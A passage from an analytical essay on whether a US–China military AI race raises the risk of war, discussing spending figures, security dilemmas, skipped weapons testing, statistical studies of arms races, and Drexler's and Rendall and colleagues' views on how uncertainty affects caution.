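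However, spending on military AI can grow rapidly while remaining a small share of the budget. If American spending on it had risen by 25 per cent a year since 2020, it would have reached about $19 billion in 2026. That would still be under 3 per cent of the 2020 budget, and would have added only about 2 per cent to total military spending over the six years. A fierce competition in software could therefore fail a test that Wallace designed for battleships and missiles. Scharre points out that most private spending on AI is not for weapons, but some of the resulting models can help an army.

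Scharre still sees danger in the competition, which he prefers to call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. Each side might automate more of its forces to keep up with the other's speed, until neither could easily control a war. He also fears that believing in a race could lead armed forces to skip tests. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the lack of testing, which shows that armed forces can skip tests even without a foreign rival close behind.

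Arms races do not reliably lead to war. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the statistical studies. Early work by Lewis Richardson and Wallace found that rapid arming and war tended to occur together. Michael Horn found in 1987 that short bursts of arming did not raise the risk of war. Susan Sample found in 1997 that most arms races did raise it, but not those between bitter rivals or those involving nuclear build-ups. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl that seems to contradict her finding about rivals, since it found arms races most dangerous within an existing rivalry.

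The studies reach conflicting conclusions about rivals with nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, the case that matters most here. States also arm because they expect war, so arming and war would be correlated even if arming never caused war. And statistics on arms races come mainly from spending and weapons that outsiders could count, so they provide little evidence about whether a hidden capability is more dangerous than a visible one of the same size.

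### Whether uncertainty makes states cautious

Uncertainty could even help to keep the peace. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that no state can be confident of winning, because a state does not know which research methods will succeed, what its rival has built or stolen, or whether a system that works in a laboratory will work in war. It may not even know how much of its own infrastructure is compromised. In 2023, for example, Americans discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American networks for years. Drexler thinks doubts like these should push governments to cooperate, for example on ways to verify limits on weapons without exposing the weapons' details.

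He sees more danger in certainty, because a state convinced it was losing might take extreme measures before its rival's lead was complete. It might, he suggests, set off a nuclear explosion high above the sea off the rival's coast, which could disable data centres far inland without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that its rival would not respond by destroying cities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives Drexler some support, though it concerns accidents rather than attacks. In the model, states take the most care when they don't know their own chances, and more care when effort doesn't reliably lead to victory. Drexler describes both kinds of doubt. A government that trusts its own programme and is unsure only about its rival's has less reason to be cautious. The missile gap shows how easily such a government can prepare for the worst case. Drexler warns that one side's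 reasonable precautions may look like aggression to the other, so his argument works best for leaders who doubt their own side's claims as much as the enemy's.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more worried about uncertainty. AI is so hard to count and test that two governments could easily disagree about who is stronger. A secret cyberattack could widen the disagreement, because the victim might enter a confrontation without knowing its systems no longer worked properly. Both sides might then expect to win, as in Fearon's argument. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could flood leaders with data during a crisis and leave them less time to judge it.

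But they also see reasons for restraint. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it. The United States and China also seem very unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, although either might take the risk if it saw the other about to gain a decisive advantage.

Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that wars such as the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI. They think it plausible but uncertain that this raises the risk of a great-power war, and say any increase may be modest. The effect depends partly on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to extremely heavy losses in massed armoured attacks, and a technology that protects defenders gives states less reason to strike first.

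It is also unclear whether both powers are racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is, at least judging by its public statements and behaviour. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which may benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could still feel compelled to race if it believed the United States was doing so. An American programme based on an overestimate of China's ambitions could therefore cause China to start racing.
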